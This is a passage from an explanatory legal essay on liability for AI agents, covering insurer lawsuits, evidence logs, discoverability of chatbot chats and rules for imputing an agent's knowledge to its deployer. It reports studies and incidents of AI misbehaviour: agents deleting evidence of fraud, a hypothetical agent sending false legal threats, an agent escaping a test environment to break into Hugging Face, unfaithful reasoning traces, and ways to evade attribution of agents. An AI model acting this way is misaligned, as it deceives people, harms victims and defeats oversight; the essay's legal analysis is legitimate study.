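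The statute would have made little difference to the insurers, since both say that people made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, lists 23 defences, including the fault of third parties, good faith and the overriding force of federal law, but not that nH Predict acted on its own. The California definition of artificial intelligence also requires a system that can infer from its input how to generate an output. It is doubtful that PxDx would qualify, because looking up pairs of codes in a list involves very little inference.

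### Delay and missing proof

The argument that the software is a separate actor failed in the one case where a deployer tried it. Other versions of the defence have not yet ended the lawsuits against Workday and the insurers. But defendants have benefited from opacity in less obvious ways.

The clearest example is in the Cigna case, where three of the six original patients lost most of their claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their bills. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Drozd relied on a sworn statement from a Cigna medical officer, who said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' files contained none. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the program, but they had no evidence of this.

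It is hard to see how the patients could have obtained evidence, since the two sides had not yet begun to exchange it and Cigna held the relevant records. The Third Circuit was more generous to the Atlantic City hotel guests, who were in a similar position. Judge Drozd's ruling is still defensible, because Cigna had produced sworn evidence on the point and the patients had produced none.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Cigna denied Randall Rentsch's claim in February 2018, and he says that he learned about PxDx only from ProPublica's article five years later. Cigna argued that he had sued too late, and the judge did reject some claims on grounds of timing, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. (Rentsch's complaint also says that he had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, so his is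 not the best example of a patient whom an insurer kept in the dark.)

In the UnitedHealth case the patients have had more success in obtaining evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether the company meant it to take over physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce the records of its internal AI Review Board and documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators. The court allowed requests for records going back to 2017, partly because a Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. (The two arrived together, so the increase does not show that the program caused it.)

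UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's source code, data or rules. Source code determined the outcome of the California case against Yardi, but the question here is who made the decisions, and emails and staff targets will probably be better evidence of that than code. The patients will still have to show how closely people followed the program without seeing its rules.

This takes time and costs both sides money. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages. It then got a 30-day extension, until 29 April, for the documents that the March order required, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In the summer it asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition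 to Defendants' Motion* (2026), pointing out that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth replied that it had not understood their theory of damages well enough to raise the defence sooner. The court allowed the change on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

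Moffatt, who had a screenshot and no lawyer, got a decision 15 months after the flight. The elderly patients suing UnitedHealth were still preparing their expert evidence almost three years into their case. By September 2026, the estates of two more of them, Carol Clemens and William Hull, had taken over their claims.

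## What records reveal about who knew

The patients suing UnitedHealth depend on the company's own files for much of what they hope to prove. Software usually records the decisions it makes, so a principal who delegates to it in order to know less may leave more evidence than one who gives orders in person.

Glad of the Justice Department made this argument to competition lawyers in his May 2026 speech. An automated bid is a structured record, which investigators can sort and compare with thousands of others. A change to a program's parameters has a timestamp, and a question to a pricing chatbot leaves a log. Conspirators who used a yellow notepad left much less evidence. If the apartment manager had agreed on rents with a competitor in a car park, there might be nothing to find. Her pricing program leaves records of the nightly data transfers, the date someone turned on auto-accept, and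 three years of recommendations with her response to each.

More people also know something. Glad lists the engineers who built the tool, the data scientists who chose its training data, the product managers who approved it, the account managers who sold it to competitors, and any compliance staff who reviewed it. Any of them may report what they know, and the department now pays for such reports. In January 2026 it announced its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information that led to bid-rigging charges over online used-vehicle auctions. A company can avoid conviction by confessing before its fellow conspirators do, but it now has to hurry in case one of its own employees reports the scheme first.

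The auction case supports the claim about witnesses better than the claim about logs. The bidding happened online and presumably left many records, yet by Glad's own account it took an insider to detect the scheme. Logs seem most useful once somebody has told investigators where to look. Insiders may also know less than the list suggests, since an engineer can build a data feed without learning what the customers have promised one another. Glad warned that insiders could be prosecuted themselves, which gives them reason both to report early and to keep quiet.

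### Running the program again

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) gives another reason why software can make wrongdoing easier to prove. An employer who turns down a 58-year-old can offer a plausible reason and may even believe it, and nobody can rerun his decision with a 35-year-old applicant. But an investigator can submit the same application to a screening program repeatedly, changing only the age, and can check what the developer built the program to predict and which data trained it. The argument holds only if the law makes firms keep these materials and hand them over.

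The same test would work on rents. An investigator could run the apartment manager's program with and without the competitors' leases. If the recommended rent fell from $2,330 to $2,150 without them, the test would show that the leases had raised it by $180. It would not show that the manager knew about the leases, but it might show how easily she could have found out, which matters under a rule that requires only negligence.

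The investigator needs the program as it was at the time, though. RealPage regularly retrained its newer program, and AI companies withdraw old models. A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so a test of the rent-collection agent might show only that it threatens a lawsuit in 12 of 100 runs. That is useful evidence of risk, but it can't explain why a particular tenant got a threat.

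### What each record can prove

Suppose the owner who told an AI agent to recover overdue rent is in court because the agent threatened tenants with lawsuits nobody meant to file. Her systems might hold five kinds of record.

| Record | Example | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Recover 95% of the arrears by the end of the month. Be firm." | What she asked for | Whether she expected false threats |
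| Settings | Someone turned off requests for confirmation on 4 March | What someone chose, and when | Who chose it, and why |
| Inputs | The agent opened a file showing that no lawsuits were planned | What information the system had | Whether any person had it |
| Dashboard | Her account opened a page listing "legal notices sent: 14" | What the system displayed, and to which account | Whether she read it |
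| Reasoning | "Mentioning court should get a faster reply" | What the model wrote before it acted | Whether this was its real reason |

Prompts are most damaging when a principal has explained the whole plan to the software. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision, shows how this can happen. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million in 2021. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, and agreed not to fire the three people who ran it without cause. In 2025 Krafton's forecasts showed that a new game could trigger a payment of about $192 million. A colleague warned the chief executive, Changhan Kim, that firing the three for cause would not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit, so Kim asked ChatGPT what to do.

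The chatbot told him the payment would be "difficult to cancel". According to eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026), the court found that Krafton then "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". Krafton locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and fired all three, saying the game was not ready. During the lawsuit it gave different reasons, which Vice Chancellor Lori Will rejected as pretexts. In March 2026 she reinstated the studio's chief executive. The two sides settled in July, and he stepped down as part of the deal, as Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

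Kim might well have lost without the chatbot. The court also had messages in which he worried about looking like a "pushover", and one in which an employee suspected colleagues of "trying to create excuses" not to pay. His mistake was to be frank in writing, and people made that mistake before chatbots existed. The rent collector's prompt is much less incriminating, because an honest landlord could have written the same words.

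Her settings may reveal more, because changing one could be the deliberate action that willful blindness requires. Suppose the agent asked on 3 March whether it should threaten a tenant with court, and she turned off its questions the next day. The timing would be evidence that she suspected something and acted to avoid hearing more. But a setting can mislead, because the vendor may have pressed for it, as RealPage did with auto-accept.

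An input log is mainly evidence about the system. It could prove that the apartment manager's program used a competitor's leases without proving that she ever saw one. (When a company counts as knowing what its computers store is a separate question.) A dashboard log comes closer to proving knowledge because it links a fact to a person's account and a time. It can also help the defence if it shows that the owner's screen displayed only the money recovered. An owner who wants to stay ignorant can ask for a dashboard that shows only totals, but her email asking for it also becomes a record.

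### Why a model's reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may leave out what influenced the model, even when it looks like a confession. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can produce sensible reasoning that omits what decided its answer.

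The Vending-Bench emails also show that it is hard to infer a motive from recorded reasoning. The reasoning contained no wrongful aim behind the false claims, but it did contain some behind emails that had looked innocent. If the collection agent wrote "we won't sue, but saying so will frighten him", that is fairly good evidence of how it came to send the threat. If it wrote only "send firm reminder", a court should be slow to conclude that the threat was an accident.

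A model's recorded reasoning helps to prove what its owner knew only if she read it or someone warned her about what it contained. An owner who stores thousands of pages of it and reads none is in an awkward position, because she has kept evidence against her agent without learning anything from it.

### Whether the other side can read the chats

US courts generally treat prompts and chatbot answers like emails, according to the law firm Katten in *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A party to a lawsuit must hand over any that are relevant, including those stored on an AI company's servers if the party can log in and download them. The disputed rulings of 2026 mostly concern people who used AI to prepare for litigation.

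Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, pleaded not guilty after a grand jury charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and he later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of the reports when they searched his home. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that prosecutors could read them.

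Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Judge Jed Rakoff thought this alone ruled out privilege. He added that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations, train on them and disclose them to others, so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. The reports did not become privileged when he later shared them with his lawyers. A separate rule protects "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because the lawyers had not asked for the reports. He left open whether the answer would have been different if they had.

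Several civil courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. In June the Texas Business Court protected most of the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who was not a lawyer. National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) explains that Texas protects what a party prepares for its own lawsuit, whether or not a lawyer asked for it. The court also reasoned that typing something into ChatGPT doesn't disclose it to an opponent. The next day, a New York court quashed subpoenas for prompts and outputs, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*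 (2026).

Courts also disagree about whether expert witnesses must disclose their AI prompts. In September a federal judge in Nevada protected an expert's prompts but ordered the release of case summaries that the AI had written for the expert, according to Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026). In November a federal judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to disclose the prompts that its expert's team had used to select documents for her. The judge considered the prompts part of the basis for her opinions.

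The protective rulings would do little for the rent collector, because she wrote her prompt to collect money, not to prepare for a lawsuit. She would have a better claim to protect a later chat about how to defend herself. But if she had asked a chatbot in March, before any dispute began, whether it is legal to threaten tenants with lawsuits without intending to file them, her question could become the best evidence that she suspected something was wrong.

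### Logs that nobody kept

A court can't order a party to produce a record that no longer exists. In the Connecticut case, the environmental group had already told its opponent that it had stored no experimental prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody kept a complete record. The group has until 18 December 2026 to comply with the order.

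The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party can foresee a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, a judge may tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An automatic deletion schedule makes that intent harder to prove, so a company that sets its agent's logs to expire after seven days, long before anyone complains, may lose them without penalty.

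Deleting a chat may not remove every copy. The sellers of Unknown Worlds complained that Krafton had said its ChatGPT logs no longer existed. Blaze Media's *Embattled CEO caught asking ChatGPT for corporate takeover plan* reports that Krafton called this a distraction from the sellers' own efforts to destroy evidence, and that Kim had shared the chatbot's strategies with colleagues. The AI company may also have a copy. Katten reports that in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion. The court later rejected OpenAI's argument about users' privacy and required it to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*. A tenant with a small claim against a landlord is unlikely to win an order on that scale.

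A company can also keep an existing record out of reach by treating it as a trade secret or refusing to share it. The patients suing UnitedHealth, for example, cannot see the rules inside nH Predict. A deployer may itself be unable to get records from its vendor. If the contract gives the deployer no right to the logs, it can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over, and the other side has to pursue the vendor separately.

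An AI agent might also destroy the evidence. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank and told them to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee writes that he has found fraud and will tell the authorities. The chief executive invites him to the basement, and the employee then messages a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and asks it to delete the man's messages.

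The agents suppressed evidence of fraud or violence in 105 of 160 runs. Four models never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. The scenario is lurid, the instructions strongly encouraged deletion, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. But in 85 of those 105 runs, the agent first wrote that it was suppressing the evidence. An executive who uses an agent to clean up the files may therefore create an explicit record of the cover-up, which he would also have to delete.

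### When nobody can find the operator

These records are useless to a victim who doesn't know whose they are. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh couldn't tell from the post who was running the agent. An operator who can't be identified doesn't need to deny knowledge, because nobody knows whom to ask.

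Even a large company may not know at first that an attack came from its own agent. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show how the evidence is divided. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI noticed strange activity in its test. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected. The victim of an attack can see what the agent does, and the company that supplies the model has logs linked to a customer's account, but neither can match the two alone.

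Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match an unknown agent's conversation to an AI company's logs. If a tenant is getting threats from such an agent, the police or another authorised body take over the tenant's side of the conversation and insert an unusual reference code. They then ask AI companies to search their logs from the few minutes around that message for the code. This works almost perfectly if the operator isn't trying to hide, and the researchers recovered every code they put into a conversation.

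An operator who wants to hide can have another program reword each message before it reaches the model. The researchers therefore also tested signals meant to survive rewording, such as a combination of five writing habits drawn from a list of 30. When a match required three of the five habits, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations. This fell to 83.1% after general rewording, and to 19.2% when the rewording program knew the list and targeted each habit on it. Using nine habits instead of five made evasion much harder, and the targeted rewording then also lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a debt collector needs.

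The three-out-of-five search also flagged 1.5% of unmarked conversations, which is a bigger problem than it first appears. If an AI company had 10,000 conversations under way at the time, the search would flag about 150 innocent ones alongside the right one. A stricter version requiring six habits out of nine would flag about 20 innocent ones, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. The researchers present the matches as candidates for a person to review. They would be a poor basis for suspending accounts automatically.

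The method reduces users' privacy even when it works, because the AI company must keep logs that link conversations to accounts and search the logs of everyone who was using the service at the time. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting this by keeping the search inside the company, accepting requests only from authorised bodies and recording every request. Their method cannot trace an agent that runs on the operator's own computers, so someone who plans to use an agent for fraud may accept a weaker model to avoid being traced.

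Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would instead identify the owner in advance. They call tying every AI action to a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules requiring banks to verify their customers' identities. "Thick" identity means telling one AI agent from another, which is harder because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. To do both, they propose the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate traceable to the owners.

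This would give the threatened tenant a name without a search of other people's conversations, but the owners would lose their anonymity before anyone had accused them. They would also keep some deniability. The tenant could sue the A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues suggest its owners could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. An owner who let the agents run the business and never looked at the logs would then argue that she couldn't have prevented threats she didn't know about.

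## Counting what the system knows as the deployer's knowledge

A used-car dealer lets an AI agent answer customers and close sales. On Monday a garage that serviced a hatchback for its previous owner emails the dealer to say that the front brakes are failing. The agent opens the email while looking up the car's service history, but no employee reads it. On Tuesday a customer asks about the brakes. The agent tells her the car is in sound condition, and she buys it for $9,000.

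The customer may have claims that don't depend on whether the dealer knew about the brakes, such as breach of a promise about the car's condition. But to prove fraud, she would generally have to show that the dealer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A log can prove that the agent opened the email. Whether the dealer counts as knowing its contents depends on attribution, a legal rule that counts one actor's acts, knowledge or intent as another's.

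### If a salesman had read the email

If a human salesman had known about the bad brakes, the dealer would clearly have notice of them too, even if the salesman told nobody. Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, a principal has notice of a fact that an agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputation. A car's condition is material to selling it. Without imputation, an owner could avoid notice by telling the staff to keep bad news to themselves. A cleaner's glimpse of the email on a screen would not give the dealer notice, because the brakes have nothing to do with her job.

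The main exception is narrow. It covers an agent who acts against the principal, intending to serve only himself or somebody else. A salesman who hides the email to earn his commission is also making money for the dealer, so the dealer still has notice. Even if the salesman had truly betrayed the dealer, the exception would not help the dealer against a customer who bought in good faith. It would rarely protect the deployer of an AI agent either, since an agent that conceals a fault to meet its sales target is still working for the dealer. The exception fits better if a competitor has hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in an email, but it would still not help against a customer who bought in good faith.

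The harder problem is applying section 5.03 to software at all. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the Restatement's definition of agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and an instrument has no knowledge to impute. If the dealer's own mechanic had written the email, his knowledge would be imputed to the dealer and the software would hardly matter. The dealer gains deniability from the agent only because no person working for the dealer knows the fact.

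Some statutes recognise "electronic agents". Gervais and Nay point out that a contract such a program makes can bind a company even if nobody reviewed it. That makes the sale of the hatchback valid, but it doesn't settle what the dealer knew at the time.

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, comes closer. Under the code, information that reaches an organisation counts once it comes to the attention of "the individual conducting that transaction", or once it would have if the organisation had exercised due diligence. The drafters assumed that a person would conduct the transaction. A court could treat the agent as that individual, or it could ask whether a careful dealer would have made sure that a person saw emails about faulty brakes. The second approach seems more natural, and the court wouldn't have to decide what software knows.

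English law can be more favorable to the dealer. *Catching the Corporate Conscience* (Bant, 2022) describes a rule that attributes to a company only the state of mind of its "directing mind and will", usually the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other senior people. A 2023 statute extended attribution to senior managers for fraud and other economic crimes. Where the "directing mind" rule applies, even a human salesman's knowledge may not count as the company's.

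### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes each employee knows only part of a fact. Suppose one person at the dealership knows the garage reported fault code C12 on the hatchback, and another knows that C12 means failing brakes. Neither knows that the hatchback's brakes are failing, but a court that adds their knowledge together could find that the dealer knows it.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the leading case for counting what a system knows as the deployer's knowledge. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank didn't report these withdrawals, although federal law required it to report cash transactions above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if different employees knew different parts of the reporting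 requirement, the bank knew them all. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. It reasoned that companies divide work into small pieces and should not be able to plead ignorance on the grounds that no single employee saw the whole.

Critics object that combining innocent pieces of knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. They also doubt that the court needed the theory in this case, because there was evidence that employees had been flagrantly indifferent to the bank's duties, which looks more like willful blindness. In 2010 another federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money. Gervais and Nay present aggregation as one way courts convict companies, which makes it sound more settled than it is. In Australia, according to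 Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, a common type of statute also requires one officer, employee or agent to have the whole state of mind.

Even the broad version would not help the customer, because no employee knew any part of what the garage reported, so there is no employee knowledge to combine. A firm that hands a whole task to software may therefore have less collective knowledge than one that divides the task among ten people.

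### Treating software as a store of knowledge

Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed a more direct solution in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Roughly, they would count an artificial agent as knowing a fact if it acquired the information reliably, has ready access to it and can use it to do its job. The law could then attribute that knowledge to the principal, much as it attributes an employee's knowledge to an employer, without deciding whether the program is conscious or understands anything.

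This test works well for the hatchback, because the agent had the email open and could have used it to answer the customer. But "ready access" covers much more now than it did in 2011. An agent with a search tool can reach any public recall notice or owners' forum within seconds. If all of that counted, a dealer would be treated as knowing almost anything a customer could later find online. The test also gives the dealer a reason to keep the agent out of the inbox, because the dealer would then count as knowing less, even though the agent's answers would be worse.

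In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis argues that if a company relies on its servers and algorithms as it once relied on employees' memory and judgement, the law should sometimes treat it as knowing what they contain. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing employees with software. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people.

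On this approach, whether the company knows something depends on how it uses the information. If the dealer's agent regularly consults the inbox before answering customers, the inbox works much like a salesman's memory. An unopened email is a harder case, because it resembles a page that a stranger slipped into Otto's notebook and that Otto has never read. It would be odd to say that Otto knows what is on that page.

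### Reading a company's mind from its practices

Bant would look at how the company operates instead of at what its software contains. Under her model, systems intentionality, a company's regular practices, including automated ones, reveal what it knows and intends. In her analogy, someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake a cake and presumably knows the steps, even if a food processor does the mixing. A cook who says she is making a cake but produces pancakes may have made a mistake, though she has to prove it. If she keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, that excuse is no longer believable.

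To judge the dealer, Bant would look mainly at what normally happens to emails about faults. If the agent has described every car as sound for a year and nobody has set it up to flag reported faults, she would treat the missing step as a choice. She would also expect a company to react when its system causes harm, so changing nothing after the first complaint would count against the dealer.

This argument is persuasive about the dealer's general practice but less so about the hatchback. A dealer can know that its sales system ignores fault reports without knowing that a particular car had one. The comparison with a recipe also fits conventional software better than an AI agent. A cook knows the steps because the recipe lists them, but a dealer who tells an agent to sell cars is more like someone who orders a cake without asking what is in it. Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making"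 and treats the code's settings and defaults as the company's choices. But the dealer did not choose how a language model would treat an email from a garage, and might not have been able to predict it.

Some judges of the High Court of Australia used similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned a college whose students paid for vocational courses with government loans. The college removed safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they had enrolled. Such people were then more likely to still be enrolled on the date when the college could claim their fees. All seven judges upheld the finding that this was unconscionable, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*.

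Justice Gordon reasoned that companies "think" and act through systems, and that systems are "inherently purposive". Justice Edelman took a related approach in a separate opinion. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as also supporting Gordon's reasoning, which would mean that four of the seven judges accepted some form of the idea. Bant, who developed the theory, says only that this is arguable. She calls the court's endorsement partial and constrained, because it dealt only with the issues in that case. Given her caution, it is safer not to treat the theory as general Australian law.

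The risks that the safeguards reduced were known, and the court upheld a separate finding that Mr Wills, acting chief executive for part of the period, had been knowingly concerned in the college's conduct. So the case also did not involve a company where the relevant information existed only in its software.

Gordon and Edelman may also differ on which systems count. Edelman described systems built with the authority of the senior people who control a company, while Gordon accepted that a system may develop "organically as a practice". If one of the dealer's salesmen had connected the agent to the inbox without telling the owner, the dealer would have a better argument under Edelman's version. Bant prefers Gordon's broader version, because otherwise a company could deny knowing about a long-standing practice whenever its senior officers had not noticed it.

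### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what the person who wrote the program knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used software on the exchange that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. In April 2017, when one ether (a cryptocurrency) was worth about 0.04 bitcoin, several things went wrong one after another.

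1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program was responsible for about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades (standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active). It stopped placing new orders for ether, and nobody received an alert because someone had disabled the warning.
2. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. On 19 April the exchange's software concluded that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
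3. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from other people's orders. It now found too few of them, so it used a fallback that Boonen had entered in advance, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether.
4. The two programs made 13 trades in the middle of the night. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which had been worth about 12 bitcoin at the earlier price.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the two customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. The court ruled for B2C2 by four judges to one.

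The majority first held that the customers had been mistaken only about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. It then considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Because both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind. It asked whether Boonen, when he set the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

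Boonen passed this test. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin, then 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that an error was one possible cause of a trade at that price. But the trial judge found that he "did not turn his mind in any detail" to how it could happen, and called this the most troubling part of the case. The appeal judges agreed that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

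Academic critics had warned that a test of this kind might let anyone who trades by algorithm escape the law on mistakes, because such a trader never knows about a contract when the program makes it. The majority answered that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. It also counted what the programmer or the person running the program knows if they learn of the mistake before the program makes the contract and leave it on to profit from the mistake.

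These answers deal with a trader who sets a trap, but they do much less about one who enters a number without thinking about it, or who is asleep when the program trades. The rule can favour a deployer who foresaw nothing in particular. Someone who had carefully listed the ways the market could fail would have been in a worse position than Boonen if that list showed that only a mistake could lead to a sale at 10 bitcoin.

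The ruling would favour the car dealer even more than it favoured B2C2. Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm that profited, whereas the dealer bought its agent from a developer who knew nothing about the hatchback. Neither the developer nor the dealer's owner was thinking about the car's brakes when they set the agent up, and nobody learned about them before the sale. But the ruling may not apply to such an agent at all, because the court stressed that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to new conditions. A language model does not fit that description, even when set to give the same answer every time, because no programmer chose the answer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for software that might have "a mind of its own".

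### The dissent's imaginary observer

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. This was easy to answer because B2C2 saw the trades at 6.15 the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and in his view people who trade by computer do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

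The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check, and that a court should not add one afterwards. That answer is reasonable for professional traders, but much weaker for a customer who asks a dealer's chatbot about brakes and doesn't know that nobody at the dealership has read the relevant email.

Mance's test gives a sensible result for the hatchback. Any honest dealer who had seen the garage's email and the customer's question would have realised that she was buying the car by mistake, so she should be able to return it for a refund. But the test relies on knowledge that nobody had. Mance used it only to undo a contract, and only because no third party would suffer. The test would be a poor basis for finding that the dealer had lied, and a worse one for convicting the dealer of a crime.

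### What a language model could "know" about the brakes

A language model's knowledge is harder to locate than an email in an inbox. In the sale of the hatchback, "the agent knew" could mean at least four things.

- The information was in storage. The email was in the inbox, but the agent might never have opened it. A firm that counted as knowing everything in storage would know the contents of every spam message it had received.
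- The agent retrieved the information. It opened the email during the task, which put the text into the input from which the model produced its answer. This is the closest equivalent to a salesman reading the email, although a model can overlook a passage in a long input, as a person can.
- The model drew the right conclusion. Suppose the garage had written only that the front brake discs measured 19 mm, and the manufacturer's minimum was 20 mm. An agent could have that figure in its input and never work out that the brakes were unsafe.
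- The model had learned a pattern. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might reflect years of complaints about the brakes on that kind of car. Asked directly, it might describe the problem well, yet never mention it while selling one.

Knowledge stored in a model's weights is the weakest basis for holding the dealer responsible. The dealer cannot read the weights, and thousands of other businesses may use the same model. The model may also answer differently if someone rephrases the question, so there may be no single belief to attribute to anyone.

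The best rule is probably to count what the agent retrieved as the deployer's knowledge. This resembles how the law already treats human agents, and the other side can often prove retrieval from a log. Requiring the agent to have also reached the correct conclusion would lead to arguments about what happened inside the model and favour deployers who bought models that were bad at noticing faults. But counting only what the agent retrieved would give the dealer a reason to cut off the agent's access to bad news. A court could prevent this by also counting what a careful dealer would have given a human salesman to read, which is close to the due-diligence rule in the Uniform Commercial Code.

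The outcome for the dealer depends heavily on the rule, and under some rules on whether the agent opened the email.

| Rule or proposal | The agent opened the email | The email stayed unopened |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | The dealer knew only if a court treats the software like a human agent | Only if a court does this and also finds that the agent had reason to know |
| Collective knowledge | The dealer did not know | The dealer did not know |
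| Chopra and White | The dealer knew | The dealer probably knew, if the agent could have found the email quickly |
| Diamantis | The dealer probably knew, if it relied on the agent to check the inbox | Doubtful |
| Bant | The dealer may have to prove that the false answer was an error and not its normal practice | The same |
| *Quoine*, majority | The dealer did not know, unless someone foresaw this type of sale or learned of the fault in time | The same |
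| *Quoine*, dissent | The customer can probably undo the sale | Probably the same, because the test assumes an observer who knows the facts |

### Where willful blindness reaches, and where it stops

If no rule attributes the agent's knowledge to the dealer, the customer can still try to show that a person at the dealership was willfully blind, meaning they strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Singapore judges call this "Nelsonian knowledge" and treat it as actual knowledge. They also allow a court to infer what someone knew partly from what a reasonable person in the same position would have known.

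The doctrine covers an owner who arranges for bad news to go only to the agent. Suppose a mechanic tells her that the hatchback "pulls badly when you brake" and that the garage will email the details. She sets up a filter that sends the garage's messages to a folder only the agent can open. She suspects a particular fault and has acted to avoid confirming it, so the doctrine should apply even though a program read the email.

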